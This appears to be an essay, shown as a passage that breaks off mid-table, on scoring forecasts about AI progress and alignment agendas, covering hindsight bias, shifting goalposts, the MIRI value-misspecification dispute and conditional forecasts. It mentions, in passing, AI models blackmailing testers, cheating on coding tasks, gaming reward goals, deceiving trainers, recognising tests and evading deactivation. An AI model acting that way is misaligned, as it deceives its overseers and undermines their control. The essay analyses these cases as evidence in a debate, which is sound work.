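Forecasters can replace vague probabilities and dates with a number and a deadline. Defining the predicted event precisely is harder, as ten forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra show. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas: playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If a task proved difficult to test directly, friends who understood current AI would decide using their best judgement.

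In August, Cotra went through the list in Planned Obsolescence (2026) with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Some items were easy to judge. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI had clearly solved the contest's hardest problem. Nobody had reported an AI that could organise a 100-guest wedding from start to finish.

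The models gave different answers about whether an AI had already organised a children's birthday party for around 20 guests. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that one probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but recorded the result as unclear. Part of the difficulty is that "can do" might mean that somebody has already got an AI to do the task, or that somebody could with enough work on the set-up. Fable's first answer on another question was that AI had met the standard for a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters. When Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

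The harder mathematics task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra had assumed that this counted as completing the task. Others replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers. Cotra decided that the wording was ambiguous but that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", because in January Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

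This is a reasonable account of what Cotra meant, and it is hardly self-serving, since it goes against Cotra's own 20% forecast. But the Brier penalty is 0.64 if the paper counts and 0.04 if it doesn't, and the log score differs by exactly 2 bits. Together, the disputed verdicts on the party, the video and the paper could move the average Brier score over all ten tasks by 0.18, which is more than the entire average score of 0.16 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster using 80% and 20% would expect.

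Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but added that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Forecasts about research agendas probably involve a similar trade-off. "Beats this baseline on this benchmark" is much easier to grade than "helps us understand the model", but it may also be much easier to achieve.

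### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 that combines numerical forecasts with a story about a fictional company. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the two parts separately. The graders could check the numerical forecasts against what had happened. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, and the best model reached 74.5%. They had also predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

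Scoring numerical predictions still requires judgement. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of them concern computing power. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against one of the project's trajectories, but 0.66 times when measured against the one on its original graph, which contained an error. Readers who disagree with these choices can at least redo the calculation.

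The project graded the story's predictions with phrases such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate", and found most of them on pace. The story described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs. The graders doubted that this was especially common but judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct, since people were using agents more autonomously. They also gave credit for a line about companies "frequently" updating their models. A reader replied that "frequently" had suggested retraining every day or week, and proposed a grade of B− or B.

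The scenario also includes a claim about interpretability, an alignment agenda. It describes researchers in late 2025 who want a conclusive answer to whether their model is robustly honest, but whose interpretability techniques are "not yet advanced enough for this". The project quotes the passage but doesn't grade this claim separately. To grade it, someone would first have to decide how much evidence makes an answer conclusive. With a strict enough standard, the claim would be true of almost any year.

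## Hindsight, reinterpretation and shifting goalposts

When the wording of an old forecast is unclear, scorers can ask the forecaster what they meant. The forecaster may answer honestly and still be wrong, because knowing what happened changes what people remember predicting.

### Remembering a forecast after the outcome

The classic experiment used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) describe asking students at two Israeli universities to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their original estimates. Students who had forgotten an estimate had to give the one they would have made before the trip. They then marked which events they believed had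 happened.

When students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. When they believed it had not happened, 57% remembered giving it a lower probability than they had, which is close to chance. The bias for events that had happened seemed to grow with time, from 67% of students after two weeks to 84% after three to six months, although that difference is borderline statistically significant.

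Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers. For events that students believed had happened, it was

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability (in %)

So a student who had given such an event 20% would typically remember saying about 61%. The real forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and the remembered one about 0.15, so an honest memory error can make a bad forecast look respectable. The 61% figure is rough, since some points on the graph rest on five or fewer judgements.

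Another 64 students had made no forecasts beforehand and wrote down what they would have forecast. Their answers showed much the same pattern, so writing a forecast down in advance seems to do little to help people remember it accurately. A written forecast can still be checked later, but most alignment researchers never wrote one.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled earlier studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991) and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues covered 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows an event happened gives it a higher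 likelihood than about 65% of people who don't know.

Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a different hindsight experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975. One succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and two failed.

Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was smaller for real-world events and case histories than for trivia questions, which is encouraging. But studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects, so telling graders to ignore the outcome probably won't protect much against it. When a grader reads a 2019 post after the event, the interpretation that fits what happened will seem like the natural one, as it will to the post's author.

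### How experts explain a failed forecast

Some people remember their forecast accurately but explain away its failure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and went back to those whose forecasts had failed. CXO Advisory's summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* lists three of their defences: the timing was off, the forecast almost came true, or the expert had bad luck. Experts also argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met.

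All four are easy to imagine in alignment:

- **Nearly right.** A researcher predicts that a certain lab will use debate in a release decision. The lab builds the system and drops it a week before the release.
- **Wrong only on timing.** Interpretability does not catch a deceptive model by 2027, and the forecaster says that it will by 2030.
- **Conditions not met.** "With proper funding, agent foundations will produce a usable theory by 2025." Funders gave some money, and the forecaster says it was never proper funding.
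- **Bad luck.** The forecaster gave scalable oversight a 90% chance of passing a test, and it failed. Forecasts at 90% should fail one time in ten.

Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to test whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have, and the same rule can reveal when a timing defence is inconsistent.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that an agenda's basic idea is sound. If it is sound, they expect a certain result by 2027 with 80% probability, and if it isn't, with 10%. Their forecast for the result is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. If 2027 passes without the result, their confidence in the idea should fall to

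(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 34%

The forecaster might reply that the deadline was always tight, and that even a sound idea had only a 30% chance of producing the result in time. On those numbers, confidence in the idea falls only to 64%. But the original forecast should then have been 24% instead of 59%, so defending the agenda this way means admitting that the forecast was much too confident.

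Forecasters who want credit for predictions that nearly came true should also give up some credit for those that only just did, such as a prediction that a method would beat its baseline when it barely did so. Few people volunteer to do this. Bad luck is the easiest defence of a failed forecast to test, but testing it requires a long record of forecasts.

### Four cases that look alike

An author's later explanation of a forecast can be a correction, a retreat or an excuse, and readers often can't tell which from the explanation alone. In an invented example, a researcher writes in 2021, "Debate will not help people judge answers they cannot check themselves." In 2025 an experiment finds that people judge such answers better after watching a debate. The researcher replies that the forecast was about debaters far more intelligent than the judge.

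| What happened | Evidence in the texts | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misread the claim | The 2021 post itself limits the claim to debaters far more intelligent than the judge | Grade the claim as the post states it |
| The author openly changed the claim | The author quotes the old sentence, admits that it was wrong and offers a narrower one | Mark the old claim as a miss, and date the new one from the change |
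| The author silently replaced the claim | The 2021 post predicts that experiments with current models will show no benefit, and the narrower claim first appears after the experiment | Mark a miss, and record a goalpost shift |
| The author stated a condition that had been implicit | The 2021 post doesn't mention the condition, but the author's other posts from that time take it for granted | Grade the claim with the condition, void it if the condition is unmet, and disclose the addition |

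An implicit condition and a silent replacement are the hardest to tell apart, because the original sentence can be identical in both. Graders can only distinguish them by checking other texts from the time. If those texts never mention the condition, the omission is stronger evidence of a replacement when the author wrote a lot. For example, someone who published ten posts on debate before 2025 without mentioning superhuman debaters has a weak case that the claim always assumed them. If the author wrote only a single paragraph, there may have been no occasion to mention them, and the grader may have to call the claim ungradable.

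An old forecast gets the same score whether the forecaster later changes position openly or silently, because a more lenient score for openness would reward the admission instead of the forecast. Openness does matter when deciding whom to trust about their own past views. Christiano, for example, has written that he was wrong to expect reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) over long tasks to matter more than it had by 2023. He also pointed readers to his old posts so that they could judge for themselves.

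### The value misspecification dispute

The best-documented argument of this kind in alignment is about MIRI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who are all associated with MIRI, think alignment is easier than they had believed.

Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing three achievements. The first is an AI that understands what people value. The second is a function that developers can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, which Barnett calls solving value identification or value specification. The third is an AI that cares about those outcomes and pursues them. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected both the second and third to be hard to achieve. GPT-4 was evidence that the second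 was easier than expected, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

Barnett stresses at the top of the post that he is not saying MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values. An AI that understood human values perfectly might still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone isn't enough to give developers a usable function.

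Even so, much of the argument that followed was about understanding. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that anyone who had concluded otherwise from close reading should start again. Barnett answered that the post had never attributed that view to him. The first error was therefore a misreading of the critic's claim.

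Yudkowsky mainly argued that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it meant that more had to be put into those preferences. In his analogy, better predictions help about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. He granted that MIRI's older explanations did not always mark the distinction carefully, because nobody had foreseen GPT-4.

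Soares, whom Barnett quotes, did not particularly recall people arguing that an AI would be unfamiliar with humanity. His impression was that they had expected an AI to read Wikipedia and work out what people value, and that the hard part would be making it care.

Bensinger thought a detailed answer would convince readers more than denials from his colleagues, so he went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He said MIRI had adopted "value specification" in 2014 as jargon for a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem, and that its use of the term had probably been needlessly confusing. He also asked what developers would gain by consulting an AI about values when they could already consult a person. Barnett thought having the function in a computer was worth considerably more than being able to ask a person.

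The quotations come from essays, talks and a paper, Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. Several fit both accounts:

| Text | In favour of Barnett's reading | In favour of MIRI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, 2007 | A safe wish would have to contain all the judgements the wisher would make, and there are a great many | The more there is to convey, the harder it is to get it into an AI's goals |
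| Yudkowsky's talk, 2016 | Programmers in a fable repeatedly fail to write a goal that captures what they want | The AI in the fable understands the programmers and hides its plans from them |
| Soares's paper, 2016 version | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" | The rest of the paragraph is about locating those preferences inside an AI's own changing picture of the world |
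| Soares's talk, 2017 | A magic broom floods a room because its instructions left out things its owner cared about | Even a small task may be hard to turn into a goal that stays safe when an AI pursues it to the limit |
| A page on Arbital, an online reference on alignment, 2017 | A function that outputs what people truly value would probably solve "the whole problem", and nobody had a workable proposal | The function has to start from a complete physical description of the universe and capture human values in full |

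MIRI distinguished between an AI knowing what people want and caring about it before GPT-4 appeared. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that raw cognitive power would not by itself stop an AI from producing a result nobody wanted. In the abstract of the 2016 version of his paper, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might not act on them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda compares this to people who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception.

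That evidence doesn't refute Barnett, who accepts that MIRI always thought getting AIs to care about human values was an additional difficulty. It would refute someone who said MIRI expected AIs to be ignorant of those values. Some of MIRI's texts also emphasize specification. An early version of the abstract of Soares's paper attributes the danger to a poor fit between human intentions and formal specification. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting its results correctly to the AI's decisions, which sounds like two substantial tasks. Bensinger's description of specification as "smallish" is a recollection from 2023, so it is weaker evidence than a text from the time.

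The full paragraph around the sentence from Soares's 2016 paper sets a demanding standard, requiring the method for extracting preferences to keep working when the AI radically revises its model of the person. GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions don't test that, so the sentence supports Barnett less than it seems to when quoted alone. The two sides also disagree about what standard the Arbital page sets. Barnett acknowledged that the page might call for something far better than human judgement, but thought such a requirement unreasonable and inconsistent with other things Yudkowsky had written.

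The passages in the table are barely forecasts, and a grader couldn't mark any of them as a miss. They give no probabilities or dates, and none rules out an AI that could answer moral questions about as well as an ordinary person long before superintelligence. Barnett may still be right that GPT-4 should have changed some minds, since evidence can count against a general outlook without contradicting a specific prediction.

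The clearest mistake on record was about the order in which AI would gain its abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's quip that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". By 2023 AI could understand many English sentences but had no such control. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language skills like GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

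Both sides also relied on memory. Barnett introduced the main claim with "I distinctly recall", Soares offered an impression, and Yudkowsky guaranteed what he would have answered if asked years earlier. All of them knew about GPT-4 by then. Barnett also supported the recollection with quotations, and Bensinger replied with longer ones, which is much more useful than memory alone. A reader who later reviewed the post remarked that someone who read Yudkowsky's old essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who had read them in 2008. This also applies to Yudkowsky's own memory of what he wrote.

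A year later, Barnett stood by the post but regretted its careless wording, and restated one of its main ideas more clearly. Barnett now claimed that people in AI safety around 2015 commonly believed an AI would rigidly pursue a subtly flawed goal, and that language models don't behave that way. Barnett said this was not identical to the original post, so a grader should treat it as a new claim. It is also harder to test because it covers a whole community instead of three people.

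Researchers' accounts of their past views differ. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has said that when he entered the field in 2017 he thought the problem was to construct a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) for an AI to maximise, and that this view was clearly wrong. Christiano says he had long expected AI systems to be good at predicting what people would approve of well before they became dangerous. In an essay, the AI company Mechanize has since made a broader accusation of after-the-fact explanation.

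### When critics raise the bar

Critics of an agenda can shift goalposts as easily as its supporters. Suppose a critic of sparse autoencoders first says that they won't find recognisable concepts, then that they won't work on large models, then that they won't beat simple baselines on any practical task, and finally that they won't expose a deceptive AI. The critic gives each success a 10% chance, and the method succeeds at everything except exposing the deceptive AI. Someone who looks only at the latest claim will see a Brier score of 0.01. The average over all four claims is 0.61, much worse than the 0.25 the critic would have scored by giving each success a 50% chance.

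Barnett once predicted a shift of this kind. Suppose that between 2024 and 2029 someone builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks nothing, follows ordinary moral norms and lets its owner switch it off. Barnett expected many LessWrong readers to respond that they had never considered this the hard part, even though Shah and a co-author had written in 2019 about how hard it was to specify such a task without harmful side effects.

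Wei Dai replied with an earlier comment in which another researcher had warned that a method might be good enough for housecleaning robots and still fail on a superintelligence. Barnett read that comment differently, but agreed that his criticism didn't apply to people who had been consistent all along. He was right to exempt them. If such a robot is built, people who set the higher standard years earlier can keep it, but anyone who first mentions it afterwards should explain why they didn't do so before.

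Raising the standard can also be fair when the old test was faulty. If an oversight method passes a benchmark because the answers were in the model's training data, a critic can reasonably ask for a new test. But the critic should say what was wrong with the old test, and should be just as willing to discard it when the method fails.

Forecasters who were wrong can also reasonably move on to a harder question. They make an honest new forecast if they say, "Sparse autoencoders worked on large models, which I didn't expect, but I still doubt that they will catch deception." If they leave out the admission that they were surprised, they are shifting the goalposts, even though their remaining doubt may be sensible.

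The best protection against shifting goalposts is for critics to say in advance what would impress them. When Bensinger asked Soares this, Soares said that one relatively impressive result would be a specific and comprehensive understanding of AI models, demonstrated by precisely predicting the next generation's capabilities and quirks before anyone ran it. A grader would still need to know how precise the predictions must be, but Soares can't easily dismiss such a result now.

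The same tests apply to a suspected shift by either side. The grader should check whether the new standard appears in a dated text from before the result, and whether the person admitted that the old one had been met or missed. It also helps to check how that person treated similar results that supported their view. A critic who accepted a benchmark when the method failed it, and objected to it only when the method passed, has probably shifted the goalposts.

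### A procedure for disputed claims

When an author and a critic disagree about what an old forecast meant, a grader can do the following:

1. Use only texts from before the outcome. Let both sides nominate passages, and include the full paragraph around each one.
2. Remove the names, and ask several readers who don't know the author what each passage claims and what would make it false.
3. Ask the author for a reply only after the readers have finished, and record it separately.
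4. Publish the readers' verdict and the author's verdict side by side.

Quoting full paragraphs guards against the problem with the quotation from Soares's paper. Letting both sides nominate passages limits survivorship bias. Hiding the author's name matters because readers who admire or dislike Yudkowsky will have trouble reading his disputed sentences neutrally. Hiding the outcome would be better still, but readers already know about chatbots. AI models aren't a good substitute for human readers, because a recent model's training data may well include the dispute.

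Graders should ask the readers concrete questions. In the MIRI case, they could ask, "Would this passage be wrong if, before superintelligence, an AI could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person?" Asking whether MIRI thought alignment was hard would only restart the argument.

Readers who don't know the author may also miss technical meanings. If "value specification" was in-house jargon at MIRI, an outsider could misunderstand it through no fault of the writer's. The readers' packet can include definitions published at the time, but a definition the author supplies years later belongs in the reply. If the reply cites an old text that everyone had overlooked, the grader should show it to the readers and let them revise their verdict. An unsupported claim about what the author meant should not change the verdict.

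The published entry for the invented forecast about debate might record that four of five readers judged it false, while its author judged it void because the claim concerned superhuman debaters. If the author had given the claim an 80% probability, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64 under the readers' verdict and no score under the author's. Someone using the record can then decide how much to trust the author's account.

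Over many forecasts, a grader can learn from the gap between the verdict based on the author's explanations and the one based on the readers' interpretation. Honest clarifications should sometimes make an author's record look worse, as when Cotra counted the AI mathematics results against her own forecast of 20%. If an author's explanations always improve the score, the grader has good reason to rely on the readers' interpretation.

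## Claims that depend on superhuman systems not yet built

Even when everyone agrees on what a forecast means, a grader can't resolve it if it is about an AI that doesn't exist. For example, "Debate will fail on a superintelligence" is a fairly clear claim, but nobody can check it because nobody has built an AI far more capable than any person at practically everything.

### Scoring a forecast with an "if" in it

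A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. For example, a researcher might say that if a developer trains a model of a certain size by 2028, there is an 80% chance that sparse autoencoders will miss a backdoor planted in it. If a developer trains the model in time, the grader scores the 80% like any other probability. Otherwise, the forecast is void.

Voiding a conditional forecast when its condition isn't met is better than scoring it by the rules of elementary logic, which count an "if … then" sentence as true whenever the "if" part is false. If nobody built a superintelligence by 2030, those rules would count both "if someone builds a superintelligence by 2030, debate will control it" and "if someone builds a superintelligence by 2030, debate will fail" as correct. Forecasters could then get perfect scores from forecasts whose conditions were never met.

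Honesty still pays when unmet conditions are void, though less than usual. Let *c* be the chance that the condition holds, *q* the forecaster's real probability for the outcome if it does, and *r* the probability they report. The expected Brier penalty is

c × [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]

The expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability *r* equals the forecaster's actual belief *q*, as long as *c*, the chance that the condition holds, is above zero. But exaggerating adds less to the penalty as *c* shrinks, so scoring does little to discourage bold claims about distant AI systems. Someone who believes 70% and says 99% adds 0.084 to their expected penalty if the condition is certain to hold, and only 0.004 if it has a 5% chance.

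Merging the condition and the outcome into one question can reward a forecaster for doubting a method that was never tested. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 20% chance of a superintelligence by 2035. The first trusts debate and gives 18% to "someone builds one and debate controls it", while the second gives 2%. If nobody builds one, the merged statement is false, and the forecasters receive Brier penalties of 0.032 and 0.0004. A grader should score the 20% forecast and void the forecasts about debate.

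The claim "Debate will fail on a superintelligence" has no deadline, so a grader can't void it and has to leave it pending until a superintelligence exists. Results on current models can't settle it, because success there may not carry over to a superintelligence, and a later version of debate might work where the current one fails. The grader also needs a threshold for what counts as superhuman. Without one, someone could argue that superhuman AI has already arrived, because several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

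A counterfactual such as "Agent foundations would have worked if funders had paid for it" is different because it depends on funders having acted differently in the past, which no future event can change.

| Claim | Can the condition still hold? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "If someone builds a superintelligence, debate will fail to control it" | Yes | Pending |
| "If a funder gives this team $10 million by 2025, it will publish a usable theory by 2028" (no funder did) | No, the date has passed | Void |
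| "It would have worked if funders had paid for it" | No, it was already false when the author wrote the claim | Ungradable |

The second and third claims are easy to confuse, because a forecaster whose conditional forecast is void may go on to say that it would have come true. The forecaster risked being wrong when making the conditional forecast, since a funder might have paid and the team might have failed, but risks nothing by making the counterfactual claim afterward.

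Researchers can sometimes estimate counterfactuals. If a funder chose by lottery among a hundred similar projects, the winners' results would be a good guide to what the losers would have done if funded. Alignment agendas are too few and too different for this method, so the most a grader can do is ask the author for a new conditional forecast, such as what the team would produce by 2030 with $10 million now.

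### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim that stays unresolved for decades may start to look unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett started the value misspecification dispute, and the three co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work. The book argues that if developers keep using methods like today's, their AIs will end up with preferences very unlike ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

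The argument has roughly five steps:

1. The book's thesis is about what existing training methods produce.
2. Nobody can test it directly, because it concerns superintelligent AI. Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding such a test would be unreasonable.
3. The thesis is therefore credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it.
4. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, and no testable ones about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".
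5. The book's theory is like this. Its authors did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and they have always said afterwards that their theory fitted the new evidence.

The fourth step leaves out the possibility that a theory about AI might draw support from something other than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce and ended up with creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because natural selection can adjust only the genome, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers also act on the network indirectly, through a scoring formula and an update rule simple enough to fit into DNA.

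The fifth step has a bigger problem, because a theory that makes no predictions about current systems can't have made a wrong one. Barnett and colleagues say the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and they point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely catch one doing this. Their complaint makes more sense as an accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares won't commit to the predictions their theory implies.

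The book's online appendix says that the theory fits current systems. It lists six kinds of incident, including AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or drove users into delusion, and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is all too human, since Hitler was a person. In a passage-by-passage reply on LessWrong, S.K. answers that almost no ordinary person would start playing Hitler because they were told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both sides can claim the same incidents because, as with "scale", nobody has said what would count as alien.

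### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares discount how AIs behave now because they expect a critical change. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they distinguish a time "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, from a time "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only "before", but the ideas have to work "after", on the first try. If they are right, nobody can resolve the forecast "this agenda will be enough" until it is too late to use the answer.

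Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They say Microsoft would be hard for anyone to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AIs will also pass through a long middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. They note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing models and patching what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered the point about slow progress by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons.

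S.K. replies with the story in *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company also improves its AI one version at a time. A middle version becomes misaligned, and nobody notices because the researchers can't read its reasoning. The story describes one way gradual improvement could fail, but doesn't show that this is likely. S.K. also argues that AIs may recognise when people are testing them, and that a model too weak to take over has nothing to gain by trying. This would explain why current AIs seem harmless, but anyone who relies on this explanation should say roughly how capable an AI must be before it no longer applies.

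Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguments from logic, reasoning that if a person can devise a strategy for deceiving an AI's trainers, a superhuman AI might use one, even if current models can't. Such arguments deserve some weight, but showing that an AI might deceive its trainers is much weaker than the claim in the book's title.

The optimistic view can't be scored yet either. We would expect GPT-5 to behave well whether gradual fixes will keep working indefinitely or will stop working on a superintelligence. The essay by Barnett and colleagues is a good argument that Yudkowsky and Soares should have to state what they expect to see before superhuman AI exists, but a much weaker argument that such AI will be safe.

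### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky has answered the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. LessWrong users argued about this in 2024, and defenders of the idea offered several examples:

- **Chess.** Nobody can predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish, but everyone can predict that it will beat a human.
- **Chemistry.** Chemists can often say which stable substances a reaction will end with, though the unstable intermediate ones are hard even to observe.
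- **Climate.** Scientists make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 but can't predict the weather two months ahead.

The climate example is the weakest because it compares an average (climate) with a single event (weather), rather than a late date with an early one. A fairer comparison is between the climate in 2100 and the climate in 2040, and a scientist who predicted the first but refused to say anything about the second would look suspicious. One user did find a case where the later date is easier to predict. If the Gulf Stream will almost certainly collapse by 2095, and is as likely to collapse before 2050 as after, then "gone by 2100" is a safe prediction, while "still there in 2040" is only a moderately good one.

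Chemists can predict the result of a reaction because they have theory and long experience. A critic in the discussion hadn't seen a comparable argument that the world will settle into one particular state after AGI, let alone a state without people. The same critic thought the chess analogy assumes too much. It treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, in a game only one can win, and leaves unclear whether "winning" means killing everyone or just ending up richer.

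So endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than paths, but the examples don't justify saying nothing about the path. The radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute shows this clearly. Nobody can predict exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour, since its chance of surviving that long is about one in a billion billion. The same theory also gives a 50% chance of decay within one minute and 75% within two, which someone with a thousand such atoms could test in two minutes.

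Another participant generalized this, replying that a sound theory of the endpoint should predict something that happens on the way, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky next month. People who correctly forecast millions of Covid infections after five months also had a figure for two months.

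A defender of endpoint predictions cited powered flight to show that they don't need an account of the path. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds do, without knowing what a working aircraft would look like. But he was right only about what was possible. "Superintelligence could be dangerous" is also a claim about possibility, so it needs no account of how events would unfold. A forecaster does need such an account to support the much stronger claim that "there is an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone this century."

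Even a theory that meets this demand may not convince anyone. One user predicted that a fairly safe AI that could do many office jobs would arrive before any deadly one, but doubted that being right would make people take the danger more seriously. The doubt seems justified, because people who expect no deadly AI at all could have predicted the same thing.

### How much an early sign can tell

An indicator is an early observable event that people treat as evidence about a later or unobservable one. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

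new odds = old odds × (probability of the event under theory A) / (probability under theory B)

If theory A gives an event 60% and theory B gives it 50%, seeing the event multiplies the odds in favour of A by only 1.2. Someone who thought the theories equally likely would raise their probability for A from 50% to about 55%. If the event doesn't happen, the factor is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the same person would lower it to about 44%.

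Twelve such events in a row would raise the probability of A from 50% to about 90%. But even if A is true, each event has a 40% chance of not happening, so runs that long are rare. On average, one indicator of this kind provides only 0.03 bits of evidence for A, so it would take about 110 independent indicators to provide as much evidence as the run of twelve. A single event to which the theories give probabilities of 90% and 10% would provide the same amount.

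The rule makes "functionally unfalsifiable" more precise. If two theories give the same probability to everything observable before a superintelligence exists, every factor is 1 and the evidence can't favor either one. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, they are in effect saying that the factor is close to 1, because developers trained the chatbot to seem friendly whatever its motives.

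If misbehaviour supports the theory of alien drives, good behaviour must count against it, though possibly much less. Suppose a certain kind of incident has a 30% chance of happening in a given year under this theory and a 10% chance under a rival theory. An incident would triple the odds in favour of alien drives, and a year without one would multiply them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78.

Correct predictions also earn little credit if everyone else would have made them. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of MIRI, which some people credit with predicting that AIs would exploit flaws in their training goals. Researchers had already seen this in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start. Anyone who knew that literature would have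 expected similar results in future, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

### Looking for indicators that both sides accept

The most serious attempt to find good indicators of AI risk took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that the eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

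Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas for indicators, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions that would take about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that participants' answers implied if the event didn't happen.

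The forecasts changed little over the eight weeks. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

The indicator that promised to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant and illustrated the result with the pair in the middle, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

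| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
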